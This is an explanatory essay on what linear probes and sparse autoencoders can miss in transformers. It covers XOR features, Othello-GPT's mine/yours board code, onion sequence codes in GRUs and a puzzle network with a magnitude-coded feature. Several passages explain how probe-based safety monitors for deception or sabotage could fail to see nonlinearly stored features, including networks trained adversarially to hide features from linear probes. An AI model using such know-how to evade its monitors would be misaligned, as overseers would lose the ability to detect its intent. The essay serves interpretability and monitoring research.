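# What Linear Probes and Sparse Autoencoders Miss in Transformers

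## What a linear readout is and what can escape it

A language model represents each token, a word or piece of a word, as a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Successive layers change this vector until the last one turns it into a prediction of the next token. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how models produce their outputs, call these internal vectors activations and most often study them with a linear readout. A linear readout multiplies each entry of the vector by a fixed weight and adds up the products, with no other operation. A high sum might mean that the text is in French, or that a user is asking for help with a crime.

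A linear readout works when the model stores a property as a direction in activation space, so that the activation vector has a larger component in that direction when the property is more strongly present. Models store many properties this way. But a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, also contains steps that are not weighted sums, and it could do very little without them. What does a transformer compute that a linear readout does not show, and could any of it matter for safety?

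What linear probes miss matters to people who monitor deployed models. Researchers first trained probes, which are small readers of activations, to diagnose what a frozen model contains. As *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) recounts, they have since turned them into safety monitors that look for high-stakes conversations or deceptive intent, often at a lower cost than text classifiers. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes that detect sabotage by AI agents, recommends them for any deployment of a potentially risky model, such as one with strong hacking skills. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes for harmful requests flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, an error that an operator would notice by checking the flagged prompts. But a linear probe raises no alarm for a property that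 no weighted sum of activations can pick out, so finding that property requires another tool.

### The parts of a transformer

Much interpretability work follows the description that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) gave in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Its central object is the residual stream, the vector that the model keeps for each token and that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a learned vector for that entry of the vocabulary. Each layer of the transformer then makes two additions, one from attention and one from an MLP (a "multilayer perceptron", a small network with one hidden layer):

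$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{Attn}(x_1,\dots,x_i), \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + \text{MLP}(x_i)$$

At any depth, the residual stream is only the sum of the embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Each addition stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it.

Attention moves information between tokens. Several attention heads work in parallel, and each of them adds

$$\text{head}(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V x_j$$

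to the stream of token $i$. The matrix $W_V$ extracts a short vector from each token's stream (often 64 or 128 entries), the weights $A_{ij}$ fix how much of token $j$ goes to token $i$, and $W_O$ turns the mixture into something of the right size to add. The weights come from a comparison: the head takes the product $(W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j)$ for every earlier token, and a softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. Given the weights, the rest of the head is linear. The weights themselves are not linear in the stream.

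An MLP layer works on one token at a time. In its plain form, which Shazeer (2020) writes out in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* with $x$ as a row vector, it is

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \text{ReLU}(xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2, \qquad \text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$$

Each column of $W_1$ holds the input weights of one neuron, which takes a weighted sum of the stream, adds a constant, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each row of $W_2$ is the vector that one neuron adds to the stream, scaled by the neuron's output. According to Elhage and colleagues, a single MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model the stream has received output from 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions.

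Newer models, among them Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral, have mostly replaced this layer with a gated one. *Prox* (2026) names SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \big(\text{SiLU}(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}, \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

SiLU is a smoothed ReLU, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron now takes two weighted sums of the stream, applies SiLU to one and multiplies the result by the other. The gated layer has three matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut the neurons from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep the same number of parameters. It still predicted missing text slightly better, with a log-perplexity (lower is better) of 1.636 against 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement.

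After the last layer, an unembedding matrix takes one weighted sum of the stream for each entry in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. A normalisation step rescales the vector to a standard size before the unembedding, and usually before each attention and MLP layer.

### Tools for reading activations

A linear probe is a linear readout that somebody has trained on labelled examples, for instance on answers marked honest or dishonest. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has a compact formula that covers linear and nonlinear probes alike. The probe gives an activation $h$ the score

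$$z(h) = w^\top \phi(h) + b$$

and flags the token if the score is above zero. For a linear probe, $\phi(h)$ is just $h$. The paper's nonlinear probe uses $\phi(h) = \text{ReLU}(Eh + e)$, which has the same form as the hidden layer of an MLP, and so it can combine entries of the activation before it answers. There is an intermediate design as well, a group of linear probes at the same layer that flags a token when any one of them fires. Each member draws a flat boundary through activation space. The group takes a maximum over its members before it answers, and that already makes it nonlinear.

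Probes need labels, so a person has to think of the property first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does without them. It is a dictionary of directions, trained to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few of its entries. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three of them on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Their SAE first computes an activity $f_i$ for every entry of the dictionary and then reconstructs the activation $x$ as $\hat{x}$:

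$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w^{\text{enc}}_i \cdot x + b^{\text{enc}}_i), \qquad \hat{x} = b^{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i(x)\, w^{\text{dec}}_i$$

Training minimises the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ plus a penalty on the total activity, $\lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|w^{\text{dec}}_i\|$, which keeps most of the entries $f_i(x)$, called latents, at zero. The largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and each of the three SAEs accounted for at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Each latent is a weighted sum with negative values set to zero. An SAE therefore picks up what lies along directions, much as a linear probe does, and differs mainly in that it learns those directions without labels.

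Probes and SAEs only observe. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, warn that the literature often runs two claims together: that a property has become readable in a model's activations, and that the model's later computation uses it. A probe supports only the first claim. The second calls for a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes an activation and observes what happens to the output. Steering adds a chosen vector, $h \to h + \alpha v$. When Templeton and colleagues turned up a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model's text drifted toward the bridge. Patching copies an activation, or a part of it, from the run on one prompt into the run on another:

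$$h_{\text{base}} \to h_{\text{base}} + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{base}})$$

Here $P$ projects onto the directions under study. If it is the identity, the whole vector goes across.

### The linear representation hypothesis

What justifies all this reliance on directions is the linear representation hypothesis, to which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave its current form in *Toy Models of Superposition*. It holds that networks represent features, meaning properties of the input, as directions in activation space. If the features have values $z_1, z_2, \dots$ on some text and directions $a_1, a_2, \dots$, the activation is

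$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots$$

The features themselves may be very complicated functions of the text. Only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

Elhage and colleagues argue from the architecture that a neuron in the next layer can respond to a feature in a single step if that feature lies on a direction, but not otherwise, because the neuron starts by taking a weighted sum. Older evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". That evidence is less consistent than its fame suggests. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75% on the original analogy tests but below 30% on a larger set of tests.

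Superposition lets a model represent more features as directions than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In one small experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When features were absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

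This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a readout along one gives about 0.31 when only its neighbour is active. A neuron with a small negative constant reduces that value to zero, but a weighted sum alone does not.

Storing features linearly is also different from reading them linearly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector used to probe for it. Suppose a model represents "cat" as $(1, 0)$ and "happy" as $(1, 1)$. A probe along the cat vector also responds to "happy", but the probe $(1, -1)$ responds to "cat" and gives zero for "happy". The best direction for reading a feature can therefore differ from the direction along which the model writes it. When many features are active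 at once, linear reading also takes more dimensions than an unrestricted decoder needs.

The essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, distinguishes two versions of the linear representation hypothesis. In the weak version, some or many features are represented as directions; in the strong version, all or nearly all are. The essay finds good evidence for the weak version and much less for the strong one. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but accepts that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

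Lee and colleagues have a different objection to the weak version, which is that almost nothing could refute it. A defender can always reply that the counterexample was not one of the "some". They propose testing the hypothesis one feature at a time, for a stated model, layer and dataset. This is sensible because a probe that works for sentiment in the middle layers of one model is no evidence that deception is represented along a direction in another.

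### Two bits and one missing answer

A linear readout can fail even when the activation contains enough information to determine the answer. For example, let $a$ be 1 if a sentence's core claim is true and 0 if it is false, and let $b$ be 1 if the sentence negates that claim and 0 if it doesn't. "Paris is in France" has $a=1$ and $b=0$, while "Paris is not in Spain" has $a=0$ and $b=1$. Both sentences are true. A sentence is true when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, a function called XOR, for "exclusive or".

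Suppose the model stores the bits along separate directions $u$ and $v$ and nothing else, so that $x = au + bv$. Any linear readout of $x$ then comes down to $pa + qb + c$ for some numbers $p$, $q$ and $c$. To be above zero exactly when the sentence is true, it must satisfy four conditions:

$$c \le 0, \qquad p + c > 0, \qquad q + c > 0, \qquad p + q + c \le 0$$

Adding the two middle conditions gives $p + q + 2c > 0$, while adding the outer two gives $p + q + 2c \le 0$. No choice of weights satisfies both, so a linear readout can get at most three of the four cases right, for instance by firing whenever at least one bit is on.

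Two ReLU neurons are enough to get all four cases right.

| $a$ | $b$ | Exactly one on? | $\text{ReLU}(a+b)$ | $\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ | First minus twice the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | no | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Two gated neurons can also compute the XOR of bits $a$ and $b$. Let $d = a - b$. If both weighted sums in one SwiGLU neuron equal $d$, and both in a second equal $-d$, the two neurons' outputs add up to exactly $d^2$, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree.

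The example shows that a linear probe's result can depend on whether the model has already computed the XOR at the point being probed. If an MLP layer computes the XOR and writes it to the residual stream along a third direction, a linear probe on the next layer gets every case right. Probes therefore need not miss XORs in real models.

### Information that a reader can use

In the ordinary mathematical sense, the layer cannot have added information about whether the sentence is true, because the bits $a$ and $b$ already determined the answer. By the data processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, no computation on $X$ can increase the information it carries about $Y$: for any function $t$, $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$. Attention can move information from one token's stream to another's, but across all the tokens together, a layer adds nothing that its input did not already determine.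 By this standard, the raw text contains everything the model will ever work out from it, so asking whether an activation "contains" some property tells us almost nothing.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start from the case of intercepted messages in cipher. In principle an encrypted message reveals as much about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, since unlimited computation could decrypt it. For anyone with limited computation it reveals almost nothing. Their remedy is to measure information relative to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted readers:

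$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

The first term is the smallest average prediction error (in log-loss) that any reader in the family can reach without seeing $X$, and the second is the smallest with $X$. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, the formula equals ordinary mutual information. When it contains only simple readers, the data processing inequality no longer holds and computation can create usable information, as decryption does. *Conditional probing* (2021) applies the same idea to comparing representations with probes.

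In the two-bit example, let $a$ and $b$ be independent fair coins, and let the readers be logistic, meaning that they turn a weighted sum into a probability. Before the MLP layer, the stream holds one full bit of ordinary information about the XOR but zero bits of usable information, because no logistic reader beats a constant guess of 50%. The rule that got three cases out of four does not help here, because a reader that assigns a higher probability when one bit is on assigns a still higher one when both are on, where the XOR is 0. Once the layer has written the XOR along its own direction, the usable information is one bit. So if a linear probe fails at layer 10 and succeeds at layer 11, the result may show where the model computes the answer, even though earlier layers already determined it.

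The same reasoning is also an argument against nonlinear probes. A probe with two hidden neurons could output the XOR even if the model had never combined the bits in the stream, because the probe can combine them itself.

### Reading linearly does not make a network linear

Attention, the MLP layers and the unembedding all begin by taking weighted sums of the normalised stream, but the model can still use a property that doesn't lie on a direction. In the two-bit example, both ReLU neurons take the same weighted sum, $a + b$. Neither neuron alone represents "exactly one on", and no direction in the layer's input carries it, yet the layer can compute and use it by combining the two neurons. The linear first step only guarantees that if a single neuron tracks a property by itself, that property lies on a direction in the layer's input, or nearly so, since a ReLU also clips. No neurons follow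 the unembedding, so whatever finally shifts the score of one word against another must be linear in the last normalised stream.

The additive form of the stream does not make its contents predictable either. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short note, considers what happens when a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the stream at some layer. All the later layers receive a changed input, and their neurons, normalisation steps and attention weights respond nonlinearly. Their own additions therefore change as well, so later states need not shift by $v$ or by any simple function of it. The note adds that one can write the state of any layered network as a sum over its layers' outputs, even without a residual stream, by giving the latest layer a weight of one and all the others zero. Steering still often works. The note treats this as an experimental result that may be partly due to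 what residual connections make easy to learn, and that researchers have to test for each method rather than derive from the architecture.

### Four ways past a linear readout

A property can escape a linear readout because the residual stream holds it in a nonlinear code. In an appendix, Elhage and colleagues describe a simple one that packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number:

$$t = \frac{\lfloor Zx \rfloor + y}{Z}$$

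With $Z = 10$, $x = 0.37$ and $y = 0.52$, $t = 0.352$. The first decimal holds a rounded $x$ and the remaining digits hold $y$. As $t$ rises, $y$ climbs from 0 to 1 and drops back ten times, so no weighted sum can recover it. A network cannot produce the sudden drops exactly, but it can approximate them with steep slopes. Even with $Z = 3$ and fairly gentle slopes, the code loses less than linear schemes that keep only one of the numbers or their average. Elhage and colleagues still doubt that models use such codes widely, because packing and unpacking the numbers takes extra layers and neurons cannot use them while they are packed. Nonlinear codes could still appear where a model has layers to spare or too few dimensions.

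A feature can also span several dimensions that only make sense together. For example, a model could store the hours of a clock as points on a circle, $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The readout that points toward twelve gives zero for both three o'clock and nine o'clock, and every other single direction also gives some pairs of positions the same value. A linear probe can still pick out any one hour, because a straight line can separate it from the other eleven, so the probe's accuracy may look perfect. But no linear readout separates the odd hours from the even ones. Twelve separate "hour" directions also don't show that the hours form a single quantity, which a model could rotate to compute "five hours later". Lee and colleagues list reports of circles for weekdays and months, and of spirals for numbers used in addition.

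A model can also use quantities that it never writes to the stream. Some exist only among the hidden neurons of an MLP layer. With four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, $W_2$ has to map very different patterns of neuron activity onto the same output vector. A single MLP layer can do a fair amount of computation between its two matrices, and it can use an intermediate step there without giving that step its own direction in the stream. The layer's input stays in the stream, so anyone could recover the step by running the layer again, but a probe on the stream does not detect it, while a probe on the neurons might. A model can also follow a rule that is not explicitly represented even among the neurons. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* illustrates this with chess, using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's notion of tacit representation. A network may move knights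 correctly through a collection of circuits and heuristics, without any part of it standing for the rule about how knights move. Someone who searched for a "knight rule" feature would find none, and would be wrong to conclude that the network does not know the rule.

Finally, a feature may lie along a direction that nobody has probed for, and this can be mistaken for a nonlinear code. Suppose a model stores $a$ and $c$ along directions, and a researcher probes for their XOR, $b$, which is on when exactly one of them is. A linear probe fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, just as they would with a nonlinear code, but a linear probe for $c$ would have worked. SAEs help because they need no labels, but a person still has to recognise what a latent stands for, usually by looking at the texts that activate it. The same essay gives the example of a variable that counts passes through some internal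 loop. Such a counter could have its own latent and still correspond to nothing in the input or the output, so the researcher would learn very little from the texts that activate it.

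## Othello boards and GRU sequences: two codes that linear probes could not read

The best-known case of mistaking an unprobed direction for a nonlinear code comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can flip discs on the far side of the board, so working out the position from a list of moves takes some computation.

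Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. The vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each playable square, and the training data contained nothing else about the board, the colours or the rules. The model, Othello-GPT, predicted an illegal next move only 0.01% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because a second copy, trained without the games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, still erred only 0.02% of the time.

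To test whether the model kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on 20.4% to 23.1% of squares, depending on the layer, which was little better than their 26.7% to 28.9% error on a network with random, untrained weights. Nonlinear probes, with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, were wrong on 11.3% of squares after the model's first layer and only 1.7% after its seventh. Their error on the untrained network was 25.4% to 26.4%, so their accuracy on the trained model did not come simply from the probes computing the board from the moves.

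The linear probes could read whether a square was occupied but learned little about the disc's colour, which explains their error rate. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time, so 47% of the squares hold a disc. A probe that identified every full square but chose colours at random would be wrong half that often, on 23.5% of squares, and the linear probes did about as well as this. Li and colleagues point out that occupancy is a linear function of the moves, since a square is full once somebody has played there.

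Li and colleagues then tested whether the model used what the nonlinear probe was reading. They held the probe fixed and changed the activation $x$ by gradient descent until the probe reported a board $B'$ on which one disc had changed colour:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $p$ is the probe and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far its answer is from $B'$. They made this edit at the last token in a middle layer and repeated it in every later layer, because those layers partly restored the original board. If $N$ moves were legal on the edited board, they took the model's top $N$ predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out. The edit cut the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over another 1,000 that no legal game can reach. The model evidently used an internal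 board, and Li and colleagues concluded that the board's representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

### Mine and yours

Nanda considered two possible explanations in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. Either the model stored and used the board in a nonlinear form, or it stored some simpler features linearly and the nonlinear probe was computing the board from them. Nanda reports that Chris Olah, a co-author of *Toy Models of Superposition*, had predicted a linear code underneath, while Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original study, expected a truly nonlinear one.

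The clue came from individual neurons, some of which fired on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 fired on odd moves when square D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when those colours were reversed. Black plays the odd moves, so in both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. The model can predict moves for both sides without representing fixed colours, because swapping every disc's colour along with the player to move leaves the legal moves the same.

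Colour is an XOR of two features that the model did store linearly:

| White to move? | Disc belongs to the player to move? | Is the disc black? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the two-bit example from the previous section, with colour as the value a linear probe cannot read. A black disc gives a positive value along the "mine" direction on one move and a negative value on the next, so a linear probe trained on all moves has no consistent direction to learn for colour. Nanda confirmed this by training linear probes on only the odd moves or only the even moves. Each was nearly perfect on those moves and worked reasonably well on the others once its answers were reversed. Nanda suggests that the original nonlinear probe had learned to read whose turn it was and whose disc it was, and to combine the two.

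Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea across the whole model. With the labels black, white and empty, linear probes reached at most 75.0% accuracy and nonlinear probes reached 98.7%. With the labels mine, yours and empty, linear probes reached 99.6%, higher than the nonlinear probes had reached with the original labels.

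The new labels also made editing the board much simpler. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's vector for "mine" to the stream at each layer, with no gradient descent. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the nonlinear edit and 2.72 with no edit. They could also remove a disc by adding the vector for "empty", which left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for the nonlinear method. Li and colleagues' edits were therefore good evidence that the model used the board, but they could not establish how it was stored. With the turn held fixed, moving the activation along the mine/yours direction can switch an XOR probe from "black" to "white", so their edits could have worked under either of Nanda's two explanations.

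Other work supports the linear account. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) also found a linear board code in Othello models, generally clearer in deeper layers, and showed that linear edits at certain layers changed the predicted moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and report that all of them learned the board's layout. This extends the original finding to more models but is weaker evidence on whether the code is linear.

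But an accurate board probe does not explain everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which the probes read all 64 squares correctly with the earliest layer at which the model's unembedding gave the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this happened more often toward the end. Perhaps simpler rules suffice once few squares are empty. Editing the model's internal board still changed the predicted moves late in the game, with 0.112 errors after the edit and 1.988 without it, so the model seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

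Lee and colleagues cite Othello as a case where the researcher's choice of feature decides whether a representation looks linear. Nanda and colleagues extend the point with an imaginary neuron that tracks the squared distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this code nonlinear, but someone who starts from Newton's law of gravitation, which uses squared distance, would see a linear code for the natural quantity.

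The odd-and-even test takes little compute to run on other models. If a probe fails on a whole dataset but succeeds within each half, and the two halves give opposite directions, the property is probably an XOR of a linear feature with whatever separates the halves. The hard part is guessing how to divide the data. In Othello, the player to move was an obvious candidate, at least in hindsight, but a conversation offers many more candidates.

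### A sequence stored by size

Relabelling does not rescue the linear probe in the case that Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, describe. They studied recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry everything they have read in a single vector, the state. A gated recurrent unit (GRU) updates this state by

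$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

where $u_t$ is a proposed new state, computed from the current token and the old state. The gate $z_t$ has one value between 0 and 1 for each entry of the state. A value of 1 replaces the old entry, and a value of 0 keeps it.

Csordás and colleagues trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 units to repeat a sequence. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a marker, and then had to output the same tokens in order. The 48-unit network got 95% of sequences completely right, the 64-unit network got 97%, and the larger ones got all of them.

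The first clue to how the GRUs stored sequences came from their gates. In a 1,024-unit network, different gates closed abruptly at different positions, so each position had its own part of the state. In a 64-unit network, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered the same part of the state as the previous one, but at a smaller scale.

Csordás and colleagues built a toy model that isolates this mechanism. It gives every token a vector, whatever its position, and multiplies the vector by 0.4 for each step into the sequence. After it has read "c, a, b", its memory holds

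$$h = e_c + 0.4\,e_a + 0.16\,e_b$$

To repeat the sequence, the toy model's output layer picks the token with the largest share of the memory, which is "c". The model outputs "c" and receives it as its next input, as language models do with the words they generate. It then subtracts $e_c$, which leaves $0.4\,e_a + 0.16\,e_b$ in the memory. Now "a" has the largest share. After the model outputs "a" and subtracts $0.4\,e_a$, only "b" is left. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer before it can read the next.

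The factor has to be below one half so that the later tokens cannot outweigh the first, even if they are all the same token. With 0.4, the later tokens add up to less than $0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + \dots \approx 0.67$ of the first. All five copies of the toy model that Csordás and colleagues trained repeated every validation sequence correctly.

Two tokens are enough to see why a linear probe fails on such a code. These are the possible memories for sequences of length two made from "a" and "b":

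| Sequence | Amount of $e_a$ | Amount of $e_b$ | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, a | 1.4 | 0 | a | a |
| a, b | 1.0 | 0.4 | a | b |
| b, a | 0.4 | 1.0 | b | a |
| b, b | 0 | 1.4 | b | b |

The two amounts always add up to 1.4, so any weighted sum of them must rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant down the table. A threshold on that sum can read the first token, which changes only once, but not the second, which alternates between "a" and "b". The same difficulty arose in the previous section, where two numbers were packed into one. Here the scale of 1 acts as the first digit and the scale of 0.4 as the second.

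To find out what the trained GRUs were doing, Csordás and colleagues tried three kinds of edit. For the first, they looked for a separate linear subspace for each position. They learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position, then replaced some positions' dimensions with values from another sequence and checked whether the network output the corresponding mixture. The second kind did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. The third assumed an onion. It replaced a token at position $j$ by adding a difference of two learned token vectors, scaled for that position:

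$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{j} + \beta j + b$$

They also trained probes to recover the whole sequence from the state. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs for each network size.

| Test | 48 units | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit: one subspace per position | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| Edit: one subspace per pair of tokens | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
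| Edit: onion | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |
| Linear probe | 1% | 1% | 31% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| MLP probe | 2% | 4% | 55% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion probe | 92% | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Networks with 256 units or more have linear codes, either for pairs of tokens or for single positions. The 48- and 64-unit networks do not, and the 128-unit network falls in between. The onion edit works at every size, so its success alone does not show that a network uses an onion code. Csordás and colleagues think the edit can imitate the larger networks because their gates also close in order, though more sharply. Three results together suggest that the 64-unit network uses an onion code. Its gates close gradually, both linear edits fail, and the onion edit's success rate drops from 87% to 21% when the part of the scale that should depend on position can no longer adapt.

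The MLP probe's 4% result shows that a nonlinear probe can also miss information that is present. The successful onion probe was also a small nonlinear network, but Csordás and colleagues designed it to peel off one token at a time by identifying the strongest token, subtracting that token's scaled vector and repeating. A deeper general-purpose probe might have learned to do the same, but the MLP probe did not. Without the onion probe, the MLP probe's failure could have suggested that the state held no copy of the sequence.

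When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-unit networks without feeding the outputs back in, the networks could not peel, but they still solved the task, and a linear probe recovered 89% of the sequences. Small size alone therefore does not explain why networks learn onions. With feedback, the onion is the more compact solution. It needs 30 directions at nine scales, whereas giving every token its own direction at every position takes 270 directions, which is a lot for 64 dimensions. However, the network can only read an onion in a fixed order, so an onion would work poorly for a model that has to look up the fifth item on demand.

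### One axis, two features

In 2026 BlueDot, which runs courses on AI safety, published a network with a hidden nonlinear feature and offered prizes for explaining it. *Technical AI Safety Puzzle #1* describes a model that takes a short text and predicts eight yes-or-no features, such as whether the text mentions a food. Seven of the eight lie along directions in the activations after a particular layer, and entrants had to find the eighth.

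The model was a small five-layer classifier on top of a frozen sentence encoder, and the puzzle layer had 64 neurons. Entrants who published their solutions found that the odd feature was whether the text mentions a country. In one set of measurements, a linear probe for this feature scored 0.99 at the layer before, 0.43 at the puzzle layer and 0.96 at the layer after. Since half the texts mention a country, 0.43 is no better than guessing. An MLP probe at the puzzle layer scored 0.96.

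The model had put "country" on the axis that it already used for "food". Food determined the sign of the activation's component along this axis, and country determined how far from zero the component was. With made-up numbers:

| Mentions food? | Mentions a country? | Component $p$ along the axis | $p^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | −3 | 9 |
| no | yes | −1 | 1 |
| yes | yes | +1 | 1 |
| yes | no | +3 | 9 |

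A linear probe reads food by checking whether $p$ is positive. It cannot read country, because texts that mention a country fall in the middle of the range, with texts that don't on both sides. Squaring $p$ solves the problem. Given a random text that mentions a country and a random one that doesn't, the squared component alone ranked them correctly 97.6% of the time in the real network. All four combinations of food and country were about equally common in the data, so the model could not have been using a correlation between them.

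The next layer can recover the distance from zero with two ReLU neurons, because $\text{ReLU}(p) + \text{ReLU}(-p) = |p|$. It used more than two, arranged across a two-dimensional plane. One entrant moved activations within this plane. Moving the activations of texts without a country toward the centre changed the model's answer to "country" 82% of the time, and moving those of texts with a country outward changed it to "no country" 99% of the time. The other seven answers hardly changed.

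Entrants described the code as a bullseye in a plane, an XOR of country with food, or a magnitude on the food axis, and all three descriptions fit the table. A country raises $p$ among texts without food and lowers it among texts with food, so probing for country separately in the two groups would have worked, as probing odd and even moves separately did in Othello. Unlike in Othello, nobody has found a more natural underlying feature that would make the BlueDot code linear. Before its ReLU, the puzzle layer also held a linear copy of country, but almost all of it was in neurons whose values were negative for nearly every text, and the ReLU set those values to zero.

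This network is evidence that a classifier can work with such a code, but it is much weaker evidence about how often ordinary training produces one. BlueDot introduces the puzzle by saying that most networks represent features linearly. Several of the entrants' own attempts to build stranger codes needed an adversary, a second training signal that penalised the network whenever a linear probe could read the feature. One entrant tried to store sentiment as a ring in a layer that it shared with seven other features. The ring's radius gave the right answer 98% of the time, but a linear probe on the whole layer still scored 93%, because training had added a nonlinear copy of the feature without removing the linear one. A more successful design used three features as an address to select where in the layer to store a fourth. A linear probe for the fourth feature was only 64% accurate, but a probe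 that used squares and products of the activation's entries was about 99% accurate.

### Could a transformer store features by magnitude?

Transformers have an obvious obstacle to magnitude codes in their normalisation step. In the version called RMSNorm, this step divides a vector $x$ of $d$ entries by their typical size:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

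The learned vector $g$ rescales each entry by a fixed amount. Doubling $x$ also doubles the denominator, so the output stays the same. The older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean, has the same property. *Plain Transformers Can be Powerful Graph Learners* (2025) treats this as a limitation, because a layer that receives the normalised vector cannot recover the original's length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests that it may also lead models to store features as directions, which survive the rescaling.

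But normalisation multiplies the whole vector by one number, which keeps the proportions within it the same. In the onion memory, "a" still has 0.4 times the share of "c" after any rescaling. The BlueDot code would survive too. Suppose the component along the food axis is 1 in one text and 3 in another, while the rest of the stream has length 10 in both. After division by the total length, the components are 0.10 and 0.29, so the second is still almost three times the first. Normalisation therefore removes a code that uses the length of the entire stream, but has little effect on one that uses the length of a small part.

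Even the overall length of the residual stream vector can matter indirectly, because a layer takes a normalised copy as input but adds its output to the original. If the vector is twice as long, the layer's output stays the same but is half as large relative to the vector, so the sum that later layers receive points in a different direction.

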